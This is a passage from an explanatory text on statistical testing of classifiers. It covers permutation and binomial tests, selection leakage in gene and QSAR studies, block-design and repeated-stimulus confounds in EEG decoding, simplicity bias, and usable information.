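The ranking argument requires the labels to be exchangeable, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, every way of distributing them among the examples was equally likely. This holds if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. It fails if, for example, three patients and three healthy people contribute ten scans each. A classifier that has seen some of a person's scans may recognize the others and give them the same label. With the true labels this label is correct, because all ten scans share it, but after a shuffle it is often wrong, because the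 person's scans have a mixture of labels. The p-value will therefore be small even if the patients' brains differ from the healthy ones only as any two people's brains differ. Shuffling the labels between people, so that all of a person's scans keep the same label, would restore exchangeability, although six people allow very few arrangements.

### One accuracy, three p-values

Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied the test to brain scans of 50 people with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age. They compared the two groups using the thickness of the cortex at many points on its surface. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and leaves as wide a margin as it can. They drew training and test sets at random from the 100 people 1,000 times, averaged the results, and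 compared the average with results from 10,000 random relabellings.

Accuracy levelled off at about 71% with 40 training scans and barely changed with the size of the test set. The p-value, however, fell from 0.17 with 10 test scans to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40, because 71% accuracy is harder to reach by chance on more scans. These p-values are close to the probabilities of guessing at least 7 of 10, 14 of 20 or 28 of 40 coin flips correctly, which are 0.17, 0.06 and 0.008.

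Golland and Fischl also tried to tell from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, whether a person was looking at faces or houses. They had only 15 recordings of each kind, all from one person. With 20 recordings for training and 6 for testing, the classifier reached 93% using the whole cortex (p < 0.05) and 100% using only the visually active region (p < 0.02). The chance of guessing all six correctly is 1/64, or 0.016, so a perfect score could hardly have given a smaller p-value. They found the visually active region with a separate visual task, so choosing it did not leak information about the labels.

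The two experiments show why researchers need to report accuracy and p-value together. The dementia result has the smaller p-value, but the face and house recordings are much easier to tell apart. Golland and Fischl point out that a low p-value can come from a large difference with few examples or a small difference with many.

### Shuffling features within each class

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies two tests. The first, which computational biologists already used extensively, shuffles the labels to test whether a classifier has found any real class structure. The second, which was new, tests whether the classifier exploits dependence between features.

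In the new test, the researcher keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the values of each feature separately among the examples within each class. This preserves each feature's distribution in each class but removes any dependence between features within a class. She then reruns the pipeline, repeats both steps many times, and computes p as before.

For example, suppose half the photographs in each of two collections have a white background. In collection A, the photographs with a border are the ones with a white background, and in collection B they are the ones without. Half the photographs in each collection therefore have a border, so neither feature alone distinguishes the collections, but the two together identify the collection every time. After the within-class shuffle, all four combinations are about equally common in both collections, and accuracy drops from 100% to about 50%, so the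 p-value is tiny.

The result is different for the collections described earlier, which differ by 60% to 40% on each of 25 independent features. Shuffling the labels would lower the majority vote's accuracy from 85% to 50%. Shuffling features within each class would leave it at about 85%, because the features are already independent. The classifier has found real structure, but it only adds up the evidence from separate features.

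The test detects only dependence that improves the accuracy of the classifier being tested, so a large p-value does not prove that the features are independent. If all 25 cues were copies of a single one, the majority vote would be right only 60% of the time. Shuffling would turn the copies into 25 independent cues and raise the accuracy to 85%, so p would be close to 1 even though the features are completely dependent. The classifier may also be unable to use the dependence. In the border and background example, a linear classifier can do no better than 75%, and one that weighs each feature separately will be at chance both before and after the shuffle. In experiments on real and synthetic data, Ojala and Garriga found that the test clearly showed whether classifiers were using dependence between features.

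### The binomial test and cross-validation

Anyone with a finished classifier and a separate test set can skip the shuffling. If two equally common classes do not differ, each test answer is an independent coin flip, and the chance of getting at least 26 of 40 right is

p = [C(40, 26) + C(40, 27) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04,

where C(40, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right. This binomial test takes a fraction of a second, whereas a permutation test may require training a model a thousand times.

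Small studies can rarely spare a separate test set, so they often use cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn, each time training a new classifier on the rest. Forty examples then give 40 test answers, but the formula for a separate test set does not apply to them because they are not independent. Each example helps to train the classifiers that label examples in the other parts.

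As an extreme case, suppose a classifier gives each scan the label of the most similar training scan, and the 40 scans form 20 pairs in which each is most similar to the other. Each label is set by a coin flip. When the researcher holds out one scan at a time, a pair with matching labels produces two right answers and a pair with different labels produces two wrong ones, so the 40 answers depend on only 20 independent outcomes. The chance of getting at least 26 answers right is the chance that at least 13 of the 20 pairs match, which is 0.13. The binomial formula for 40 independent answers would have given 0.04, and the researcher would have called the result significant.

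The dependence can also push scores down, as in the earlier leave-one-out example, where a classifier that favoured the more common class got 0%. A permutation test handles both problems because the shuffled scores come from the same cross-validation procedure and are distorted in the same way. Golland and Fischl note that for most training algorithms, estimating the uncertainty from how much the scores vary between rounds of cross-validation makes the average look more precise than it is.

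### Where in the pipeline to shuffle

A permutation test accounts only for the steps it repeats. Early studies of gene activity in tumours are the classic example. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, but most studies had between 10 and 100 samples. Researchers therefore looked for a few genes that separated the classes and built a classifier from those. One team reported that two genes were enough to distinguish two types of leukaemia with no leave-one-out errors.

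Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that such error rates were too low because researchers had chosen the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only afterwards. The held-out samples had therefore influenced the choice of genes, which is a form of leakage. With 2,000 genes, about 100 should look related to any set of labels at the 5% level by chance. A gene picked because it matches the labels in the whole dataset will usually match them in the held-out samples too. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the genes again in every round of cross-validation, using only the training samples.

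On a set of 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissue samples, a linear classifier using three genes had an error of 6.5% under the flawed procedure. When Ambroise and McLachlan moved gene selection inside the cross-validation, the error was about 15%, and the classifier needed more than seven genes to reach that level. For the leukaemia samples, the error rose from zero to about 5%.

They then shuffled the colon labels 20 times and repeated the gene selection each time, using a support vector machine. Under the flawed procedure, the average error on the shuffled labels was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected procedure gave an error between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing "tumour" at random as often as tumours occur in the data.

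A permutation test exposes the leak only if the researcher shuffles the labels before selecting genes. Suppose she doesn't know about the leak and tests the flawed procedure with 128 genes. If she shuffles the labels before selecting genes, the shuffled scores are also close to 100%, so she can see that her real score is not unusual. If she shuffles them afterwards, she keeps the 128 genes that best matched the true labels. These genes have no special connection with the shuffled labels, so the shuffled scores fall towards chance. Her real score then stands out, p is small, and the test appears to confirm a result that depends on the leak.

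Shuffling the labels before running the pipeline gives a valid p-value even when the pipeline leaks, because the leak raises the real and shuffled scores alike. The reported accuracy is still too high, and the leak can hide a real difference. Colon tumours do differ from normal tissue, but if shuffled labels already score almost 100%, the true labels can hardly score higher.

Researchers kept making the error after it had been pointed out. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes it as already well known but cites nine publications with biased results.

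Chemists face the same choice when they build models that predict a compound's biological activity from descriptors, numbers that represent its structure, such as a measure of how it divides between oil and water. *SCRAMBLE'N'GAMBLE* (Lipiński and Szurmak, 2017) presents a tool that generates random data for checking these models. In one such check, y-randomization, chemists shuffle the measured activities (the y values) among the compounds. They usually score the model by R², the share of the variation in activity that the model accounts for.

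According to *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007), models built on shuffled labels should start from the original pool of descriptors and follow the original model-building procedure, so the chemist shuffles before selecting descriptors. *QSAR and molecular docking for the search of AOX inhibitors* did this with 34 compounds and 331 descriptors, repeating both the selection and the regression for each of 100 shuffles.

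With those numbers, leaving out the selection would make a large difference. A single meaningless descriptor, chosen in advance, would account for about 3% of the variation among 34 compounds on average. The best of 331 meaningless descriptors would typically account for about a quarter of it, if they were unrelated to one another. Real descriptors tend to be correlated, so they offer fewer separate chances of a lucky fit. This is why *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* found higher chance scores when random numbers replaced the descriptors than when the real descriptors were kept. It recommends comparing a model's score with both kinds of chance score. Readers who don't have the full descriptor pool can also use random numbers to check a published model, and some recently published models failed this test.

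Other chemists use the name "y-randomization" for a weaker check. In *QSAR Classification Models for Predicting the Activity of Inhibitors of Beta-Secretase (BACE1)*, it means shuffling the activities while keeping the final model's descriptors. The study also runs a check with randomly chosen descriptors and the true activities, but neither check repeats the search for descriptors on shuffled data.

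*In silico design of novel indolinone-based anticancer agents* likewise kept the same six descriptors while shuffling the activities of 27 compounds 500 times. The real model had an R² of 0.87, while the shuffled models averaged 0.19 and reached at most 0.68. That average is close to what chance predicts, since six unrelated descriptors fitted to 27 shuffled values should give an R² of about 6/26, or 0.23. No shuffle matched the real score, so p = 1/501, or 0.002. This is good evidence against a chance fit if the six descriptors were chosen without looking at the activities. If they were picked from a larger pool because they fitted the activities well, the test omits that selection step, where a chance fit was most likely to arise.

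### Classifier two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. Classical versions, such as the t-test, mostly compare one number per example. For images or texts, such as the conference papers, Lopez-Paz and Oquab train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and apply the binomial test to its accuracy on held-out examples.

When both sets came from the same normal distribution, the false-positive rate stayed within the intended 5%, apart from random variation, for set sizes from 25 to 10,000. This was true for both a small neural network and a nearest-neighbor classifier.

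The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for it. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n test examples,

power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.645 for a 5% threshold. With 55% accuracy and 100 test examples, the numerator is 0.05 × 10 − 0.82 = −0.32 and the denominator is 0.497, so the power is Φ(−0.65), or 26%. Other values follow in the same way.

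| True accuracy of the classifier | Chance of rejecting the null, 100 test examples | Chance of rejecting the null, 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 26% | 94% |
| 60% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If the two distributions are identical, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, as shown earlier, and belongs in the top row, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the distributions differ, a better model can find more of the difference and move to a lower row. So with a clean test set, the choice of model affects the power of the test but not its false-positive rate. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* likewise notes that its tests are valid for any classifier. (This assumes that the researcher settles on one model before using the test set.)

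Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the power of different tests on samples from a normal distribution and from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. They gave both distributions the same mean and variance. A standard test based on ranks did worst, because the average ranks of the two samples are the same. The neural network was among the best methods, though a specialized one-dimensional test beat it.

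The most flexible classifier does not always give the most powerful test, because it needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant benefit from more flexible classifiers in their experiments.

Accuracy can also be a poor statistic when the sets differ greatly in size. Suppose 90% of the photographs come from collection A, and 60% of A's pictures but only 40% of B's have a white background. A picture without a white background is still much more likely to come from A, so the most accurate rule is to label every picture A. This rule scores 90%, which is chance level here, and misses the difference between the collections. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* suggests shifting the classifier's cut-off to minimize the average of the two classes' error rates. In this example, the adjusted rule labels a picture B whenever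 the background isn't white and is right 60% of the time in each collection, compared with 50% by chance. The test remains valid as long as the researcher sets the cut-off from the training data.

Even with sets of equal size, accuracy discards information. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that these tests cannot use the whole sample to compute the statistic, and that counting correct answers is too coarse a measure, which reduces power. A correct answer counts the same whether the classifier was 51% or 99% sure of it. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) studied this loss in a simple setting, where a linear classifier has to detect a difference between the means of two normal distributions with known covariance. As the problem grows, the power of the accuracy test improves at the best possible rate, but in simulations it always stayed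 somewhat below the optimum. The loss is most worrying when samples are small and the signal is weak, as in many brain studies.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its right and wrong answers. Suppose there are n examples from a distribution with density p and m from one with density q. An ideal classifier puts the odds that an example x came from the first set at n·p(x) to m·q(x). Multiplying these odds by m/n gives p(x)/q(x), the likelihood ratio. When both distributions are fully known, a test based on this ratio has the greatest possible power. A classifier with good probability estimates can therefore approximate the best test even when the distributions are unknown.

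### Significant but small, or significant for the wrong reason

Power grows with the number of test examples, so almost any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. A classifier that is right 50.5% of the time on 100,000 test examples has a p-value of about 0.0008. If 50.5% is its true accuracy, the two distributions need only be 1% apart in total variation distance. A difference this small could matter in physics but would be useless for diagnosing a patient. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a reader also needs the accuracy and its margin of error.

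A permutation test also doesn't show how well the classifier will do elsewhere. Golland and Fischl stress that the test uses only the available examples and is valid only to the extent that they represent the population. If all the patients in a study are over 80, more shuffles won't show whether the result holds for 60-year-olds.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show which relationship between inputs and labels the classifier found. The pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals from a metal token would easily pass a permutation test. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the token and the lungs, so accuracy falls to chance whichever one the classifier was using.

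## When test examples resemble training examples for the wrong reason

A permutation test that shuffles labels one by one can also miss one form of leakage between the training and test sets. If test examples share irrelevant features with training examples that have the same label, a classifier can score well by recognizing those features. Detecting this requires a different kind of random label.

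### Near-duplicates, repeated people and slow drift

In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind describe a student who collects photographs of cats and dogs from friends, each of whom sends several pictures of each pet. If the student splits the pictures at random, most pets end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then label a test picture correctly because it has learned what that particular dog looks like, without having learned what dogs look like in general. Randomly splitting a dataset with several scans per patient causes the same problem.

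Examples can also resemble each other because they were recorded around the same time. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, usually in short recordings called trials. The signal drifts over minutes as the contact between electrodes and skin changes or the person gets tired. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that trials close together in time share slow drifts and background brain state. If all the trials of one class come from the same few minutes, a classifier can predict the class from signs of when a trial was recorded.

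### Two kinds of random labels on twelve recordings

Suppose a person wearing EEG electrodes looks at cats, then dogs, then cats, then dogs. Each of these four blocks produces three recordings. Each recording is a single number, and the numbers rise slowly during the session regardless of what the person is looking at. The researcher holds out the middle recording of each block, and the classifier gives it the label of the training recording with the closest value.

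| Block | Recordings | True labels | Example-level random labels | Group-level random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | cat, cat, cat | cat, dog, dog | dog, dog, dog |
| 2 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 | dog, dog, dog | dog, dog, cat | dog, dog, dog |
| 3 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 | cat, cat, cat | cat, cat, dog | cat, cat, cat |
| 4 | 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 | dog, dog, dog | dog, cat, cat | cat, cat, cat |
| Held-out accuracy | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

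The training recording closest to each test recording always comes from the same block, so with the true labels, the classifier classifies every test recording correctly without any information about how the brain responds to cats or dogs.

When each recording gets its own random label, the closest recording still comes from the same block, but its label no longer predicts the held-out recording's label. The two labels match about half the time, so accuracy is at chance and the test looks sound. With more recordings, this kind of permutation test would also give a tiny p-value, because the labels within a block are not exchangeable. Shuffling them separately removes the dependence that the researcher needs to detect.

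Assigning random labels to whole blocks keeps that dependence. The labels are meaningless, yet the classifier still gets every test example right, so it must be recognizing the blocks. If the researcher instead held out whole blocks for testing and flipped a separate coin for each block's label, accuracy would average 50%.

### Forty kinds of object, one block each

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that an LSTM, a neural network that reads a signal step by step, could tell from half a second of EEG which of forty kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, and chance was 2.5%. Six people had each seen 2,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 of each kind of object, for half a second per photograph. All 50 photographs of a kind appeared in a single block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. Every test trial came from a block that had also supplied many of the training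 trials.

Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* that the network had recognized the block, not the object. They reanalysed the original data and made new recordings of six people. Most of the detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), written when they had recorded only one person. They later found the same broad pattern in all six.

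When Li and colleagues reran the LSTM on the original data, it scored 93.7%, compared with 94.0% for a linear support vector machine and 97.4% for a convolutional network. The LSTM still scored 92.9% when it received only one millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to process a picture, so a classifier that relied on this process should have done much worse.

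The LSTM also relied heavily on slow signals. Filtering out frequencies below 14 Hz reduced its accuracy from about 93% to 32.4%. The original paper described such a filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it.

When Li and colleagues trained on five people and tested on the sixth, the five classifiers scored between 2.7% and 3.4%. This is weaker evidence, because brain signals differ so much between people that a classifier might fail on a new person even if it had learned to recognize objects.

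The new recordings provided a better test. Li and colleagues showed the same photographs in blocks, as before, and also in random order. They then gave the randomly ordered trials group-level random labels, meaning that each run of 50 pictures received a single arbitrary label regardless of what the pictures showed. The table gives the results for one person, without the filter.

| Classifier | One class per block, true labels | Classes intermixed, true labels | Classes intermixed, one arbitrary label per block |
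|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63.1% | 0.7% | 76.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100.0% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Small fully connected network | 21.9% | 1.5% | 37.8% |
| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 2.1% | 95.4% |

Once the classes were intermixed, no classifier could identify the objects, but all of them could identify the blocks, even though each block now contained pictures of many different objects. With the filter on, only the convolutional network still did well, scoring 60.5% with one class per block and 47.7% on the arbitrary block labels, but 2.1% on intermixed classes. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with video clips of twelve kinds of activity.

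They also recorded one person in three separate runs of the block design, two with the classes in the same order and one in a different order. When they trained a classifier on one run and tested it on another with the same order, accuracy on unfiltered data fell steeply but stayed above chance. When the order differed, accuracy fell to chance. Class order would matter if the classifier recognized the time since the start of the session instead of the objects.

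### The original team's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accept that slow drift inflated the original result but deny that it explains all of it. Their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8% on the original data using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, which they consider unlikely to be affected by slow drift.

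That argument is weak, because a fast signal can grow stronger or weaker over several minutes, for example as facial muscles tense. Li and colleagues' filtered recordings had little signal below 14 Hz, yet their convolutional network could still recognize blocks.

Palazzo and colleagues have better evidence from recordings made during the blank screens between blocks. If a network classifies recordings by when they were made, it should assign a blank-screen recording to the class shown just before or just after. Their networks did this between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time (chance is 5%). This counts against a strong drift that continues smoothly through the session. It doesn't rule out differences between blocks that occur only while pictures are on the screen, such as where the person tends to look. A network trained only on recordings of people looking at pictures may also fail on blank-screen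 recordings for other reasons.

Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the intermixed experiment, with six people and 1,000 trials each. With arbitrary block labels, their networks scored between 5.1% and 11.4%, far below what Li and colleagues had found. Dividing 1,000 pictures into blocks of 50 makes 20 blocks, which would put chance at 5% rather than the 2.5% Palazzo and colleagues use, and would make the drift look smaller still. So their recordings probably did contain less drift than those of their critics.

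With the true labels, however, all their networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0%. EEG-ChannelNet, which had reached 48.8% when each class had its own block, scored at chance when the classes were intermixed. Palazzo and colleagues say that intermixing suppresses the response, because the brain is still processing one picture when the next appears and because people are less likely to think about the class than when they see 50 dogs in a row. This is possible, but the suppression would have to make a strong signal undetectable.

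Palazzo and colleagues also blame the long sessions of their critics, Li and colleagues, who recorded for over 23 minutes with no reported breaks. They say this made people inattentive and left mostly drift in the signal. They put their own sessions at about four minutes, or nearly six counting the blank screens. As evidence, they report that the same type of convolutional network beat chance on labels unrelated to the pictures by 4.4 points in their shortest sessions, 17.1 points in sessions of about 11 minutes, and 50.3 points in Li and colleagues' 23-minute sessions. The comparison mixes different laboratories, equipment and tests, but drift plausibly builds up over time.

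Breaks do not remove the fault, though, because each of the original sessions covered only ten of the forty classes. A classifier that recognizes only the session can therefore narrow the options from forty to ten.

Palazzo and colleagues' last main objection is that Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person. They argue that training on everyone together makes it harder to exploit drift, which differs from person to person. Trained this way, EEG-ChannelNet scored 40.5% on the original block recordings and 15.8% on intermixed trials with block labels. They take the gap as a sign that the network had learned more than drift. Some of the gap could come from the difference in the number of sessions, because the block recordings were spread over four sessions and the intermixed ones came from a single session. The original data cannot show how much, since each person saw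 each class in only one block.

To find out whether blocks produce stronger responses, researchers could show each class in several short blocks, in varying orders, and test the classifier on blocks not used in training. The closest existing test is Li and colleagues' recording of one person with two different orders. Accuracy was at chance, but those sessions were long.

### Forty thousand intermixed trials

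Palazzo and colleagues also point out that a small experiment cannot establish that a signal is absent. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2021) used 20 times as much data, all from one person, who saw 1,000 pictures from each of forty classes in random order over ten sessions of about six hours. The group overlaps with the earlier critics, but this design avoids some of the weaknesses that Palazzo and colleagues see in the critics' earlier work. Each picture stayed up for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, and the person took regular breaks, though each run still lasted about 20 minutes. The average signal showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so the person was evidently looking at them.

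EEGNet, a small convolutional network, scored 7.0%, the best of eight classifiers. Another convolutional network scored 5.1% and a support vector machine 5.0%. With 40,000 trials, these scores are clearly above the 2.5% expected by chance. The LSTM scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%. More data would probably not have helped much, since EEGNet had already reached 7.4% with half the trials.

EEG therefore contains some structure that distinguishes the forty classes, but these classifiers can extract very little of it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that "the EEG signal encodes a clock," and that experiments in which class depends on time measure that clock. Their results come from one person and from standard classifiers, so better methods might still succeed. But the original LSTM could not recognize objects even with 20 times the data, which makes it hard to believe that it was doing so in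 the original experiment.

### Meaningless categories

Showing images in random order keeps a classifier from using recording time to identify their category, but the training and test sets can still contain responses to the same images. A widely used EEG dataset from Stanford contains recordings of ten people who saw each of 72 images 72 times, in random order. The images fall into six categories, such as human faces and fruit or vegetables. If researchers split the trials at random, a classifier can learn the response to each image without learning what the images in a category have in common.

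Kilgallen and colleagues (2024) tested for this by inventing twelve meaningless categories. Each contained one image from each of the six real categories, and every repetition of an image kept the same invented label. Chance accuracy was 1/12, or 8.3%. All six of their classifiers exceeded it, with accuracies from 10.7% for nearest neighbours to 16.7% for DeepConvNet, a convolutional network.

The same problem appeared on a second dataset, which had more images per category. Each of its five meaningless categories contained 23 images, and the six classifiers scored between 22.1% and 30.6%, when chance was 20%.

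A follow-up, *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025), measured how much the fault matters for the real categories. The study tested each trained model on new responses to images it had seen in training and on responses to images it had not. With meaningless categories, the 14 models scored above chance only on the familiar images, with accuracies between 9.9% and 19.5%, compared with 8.2% to 8.8% on new ones.

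With the six real categories, where chance is 16.7%, the highest-scoring model reached 51.3% on familiar images and 43.3% on new ones. Across all 14 models, the drop ranged from 1.4 to 7.9 points. The fault inflated a real result here, but it may have produced nearly all of the result in the forty-class experiment. It also exaggerated differences between models, since a one-point lead on familiar images corresponded to a lead of only about three quarters of a point on new images, on average.

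Kilgallen and colleagues found 19 papers that used the Stanford dataset to recognize categories, and 18 of them tested on images also used in training. The same method could appear to support almost any claim. Kilgallen and colleagues imagine showing people photographs of faces and using the viewers' EEG to predict the star sign of the person in each photograph. If the same faces appear in training and testing, the classifier may well beat chance, and someone could present this as evidence of extrasensory perception.

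The score on meaningless categories does not measure the size of the inflation. One convolutional network beat chance by about 11 points on meaningless categories but lost 7.9 points when classifying new images from the real categories. A simple linear classifier beat chance by about 2.5 points and lost 4.5. A result near chance does not show that the test is sound, either. DeepConvNet did best of the six classifiers on the meaningless categories in 2024, but in the follow-up, with a different training procedure, it was the only one of the 14 that did not significantly beat chance.

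### The same fault in newer studies

*CoupleFlow* (2026) shows the same problem in classifiers that use EEG, rather than pictures, to tell which of several competing speakers a person is listening to. In these recordings, the person listens to the same side throughout a trial, so a classifier that recognizes the trial can use that to get the answer. Testing on other parts of the trials used in training raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Sharing stories but not trials between training and testing raised it by at most 2 points, so almost all the inflation came from the shared trials.

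A classifier's mistakes can also reveal this fault. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which people wrote all the repetitions of one letter during the same part of the session. The classifier mostly confused letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just letters with similar shapes. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, we would expect these mistakes from a classifier that relies on when each letter was written.

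### Choosing the level at which to randomize

These cases suggest that researchers should randomize labels at the level at which examples share irrelevant features. For example, if they have several photographs of each pet, they should give all photographs of the same pet the same random label.

The random labels also need to be arranged in the same way as the true ones. Li and colleagues could recognize blocks almost perfectly in their intermixed recordings, but this did not make the design faulty. Each block contained many classes, so recognizing the block did not help a classifier identify the class. A high score on group-level random labels indicates a faulty test only if the true labels are also tied to those groups.

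To apply the rule, researchers have to know what the groups are. They need records of which person, image, session and time each example came from, and some understanding of which of these can be detected in the data. Each control checks only the grouping it uses, so in the Stanford recordings, labels assigned by session would not have revealed the repeated images.

The records are often missing from published work. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers on EEG classification. They judged that about a third were free of the problems they describe and about a third were affected. They could not tell for the rest, often because the papers gave too little detail. Palazzo and colleagues object that readers cannot check these judgements because the survey does not list the papers. Li and colleagues also found about a dozen cases in which the original researchers designed an experiment carefully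 and shared the data, but later researchers introduced the fault by splitting the data differently.

Once researchers know the groups, they can keep each one entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Drift makes this harder because it has no sharp boundaries, so the last trials of one block may resemble the first trials of the next. Even testing on a separate session may not be enough if every session presents the classes in the same order, because a classifier can learn how the signal changes over a typical session and use that to predict the classes in a new one.

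Some datasets cannot be repaired. In the forty-class experiment, each person saw each class in a single block. Shuffling labels between one person's blocks only renames the classes, so accuracy stays the same, and holding out a block removes that person's only training examples of its class. Within one person's data, no choice of labels or test set can separate the effect of the object from the effect of when the person saw it.

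## Changing the size, depth and design of the model

In the forty-class EEG experiment, classifiers as different as a nearest-neighbour rule and a convolutional network scored far above chance on the block recordings only because they could all use the same irrelevant signal. Researchers often repeat a task with models of other sizes and designs, and if the accuracy holds up, they take it as a sign that the classes really differ. Someone who didn't know about the blocks might have drawn that conclusion here.

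### The argument from architecture variation

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a high accuracy were a quirk of one model, models of other sizes and designs would not reach it.
2. Models of other sizes and designs do reach it.
3. Therefore the accuracy comes from the data.

Changing the model would remove some quirks. A bug in one model's scoring code should not raise the accuracy of a separately written model, and a model trained from scratch will not have seen test examples that a pretrained model saw during pretraining.

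A lucky test set is harder to expose by changing the model, because the researcher usually tests every model on the same examples. If 40 held-out scans happen to be unusually easy, most models will score too high on them. Testing the first model on 40 new scans would be a better check than testing five new models on the old ones.

If the test set is large and clean, a single model is enough to show that the structure is real, since capacity alone cannot raise expected held-out accuracy. Testing other models can then show how easy the structure is to find.

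"The data" in the conclusion also includes how the examples were collected and split into training and test sets, which the researcher may not want it to cover. Near-duplicates, recording blocks and hospital tokens are all part of the data, and many kinds of models can use them.

When accuracy disappears in other models, the first model's score may have been a fluke, or the other models may be unable to detect a real difference.

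### A difference that simple models miss

Suppose each example has two features with values 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. An example belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its features is 1, and to class 0 otherwise. This is called exclusive-or. (The earlier photographs with borders and white backgrounds followed the same pattern.)

*Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a set of programming exercises, fits a linear regression to the four combinations. Neither feature is related to the class by itself, so both weights come out as 0 and the constant as 0.5. The model therefore gives the same answer for every input, 0.5, and is right 50% of the time. A straight line can get 75%, as in the photograph example, but the usual fitting method doesn't choose such a line.

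A two-layer network can get every example right. Let its two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),

and let its output be h₁ − 2h₂. If both features are 0, both hidden units are 0 and so is the output. If exactly one feature is 1, then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 0 again. *Breaking Through*, a university course chapter, describes the general idea: the hidden units turn the input into new coordinates in which a straight line can separate the classes.

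The two classes have no inputs in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible. A researcher who tried only the fitted linear model would have concluded that the classes were identical. If accuracy on a clean test set jumped from 50% to 100% after adding a layer, a researcher would be wrong to suspect overfitting.

### A difference that every model finds

Suppose a faulty program made the top left pixel black in every picture from collection A and white in every picture from collection B. A rule with a single threshold on that pixel gets 100% accuracy. Logistic regression, a small convolutional network and a transformer with a billion parameters can all reach 100% too, given enough training examples.

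The models would agree perfectly, but their agreement would show only that the collections contain something easy to find, not whether the pictures differ in content. Even if the content does differ, once a network classifies every training picture correctly from the pixel, it has few mistakes left from which to learn anything else.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a controlled version of this case from images with a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. One class paired the digit 0 with cars and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks, so both halves carried information about the class. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images, which broke its link with the class. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs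 made essentially no difference, so the networks were ignoring the photographs.

Shah and colleagues found this extreme preference for the simplest feature with several network designs and training algorithms, even when other features predicted the class better. In one artificial dataset, a straight-line rule using the simplest feature could reach only 95% accuracy, because that feature was ambiguous for a tenth of the examples. Every other feature identified the class perfectly but needed a boundary with four pieces. The networks still relied on the simplest feature. Models with different designs can therefore reach the same accuracy even when a more accurate rule exists.

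To find the giveaway pixel, a researcher has to change the data, for example by swapping pixels between test images, as Shah and colleagues swapped digits. Trying more models would not reveal the pixel, because they would also get perfect scores.

### Usable information

Both cases make more sense if the amount of information in an input depends on who is trying to read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They start from a family of models, V, which could be all logistic regressions or all networks of a certain design. Each model assigns a probability to every possible label Y, either with or without seeing the input X. If the probability of the true label is p, the model's cost is −log₂ p bits. Then

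- H(Y) is the lowest average cost that any model in V can achieve without the input,
- H(Y|X) is the lowest average cost that any model in V can achieve with it, and
- the usable information is the difference, I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the exclusive-or data, the best prediction made without the input has a log loss of 1 bit per example. The best logistic regression still gives each class a probability of ½ when given the input, so its loss is also 1 bit and the usable information is 0. Two-layer networks can bring the loss on the same data arbitrarily close to 0, so for them the usable information is 1 bit.

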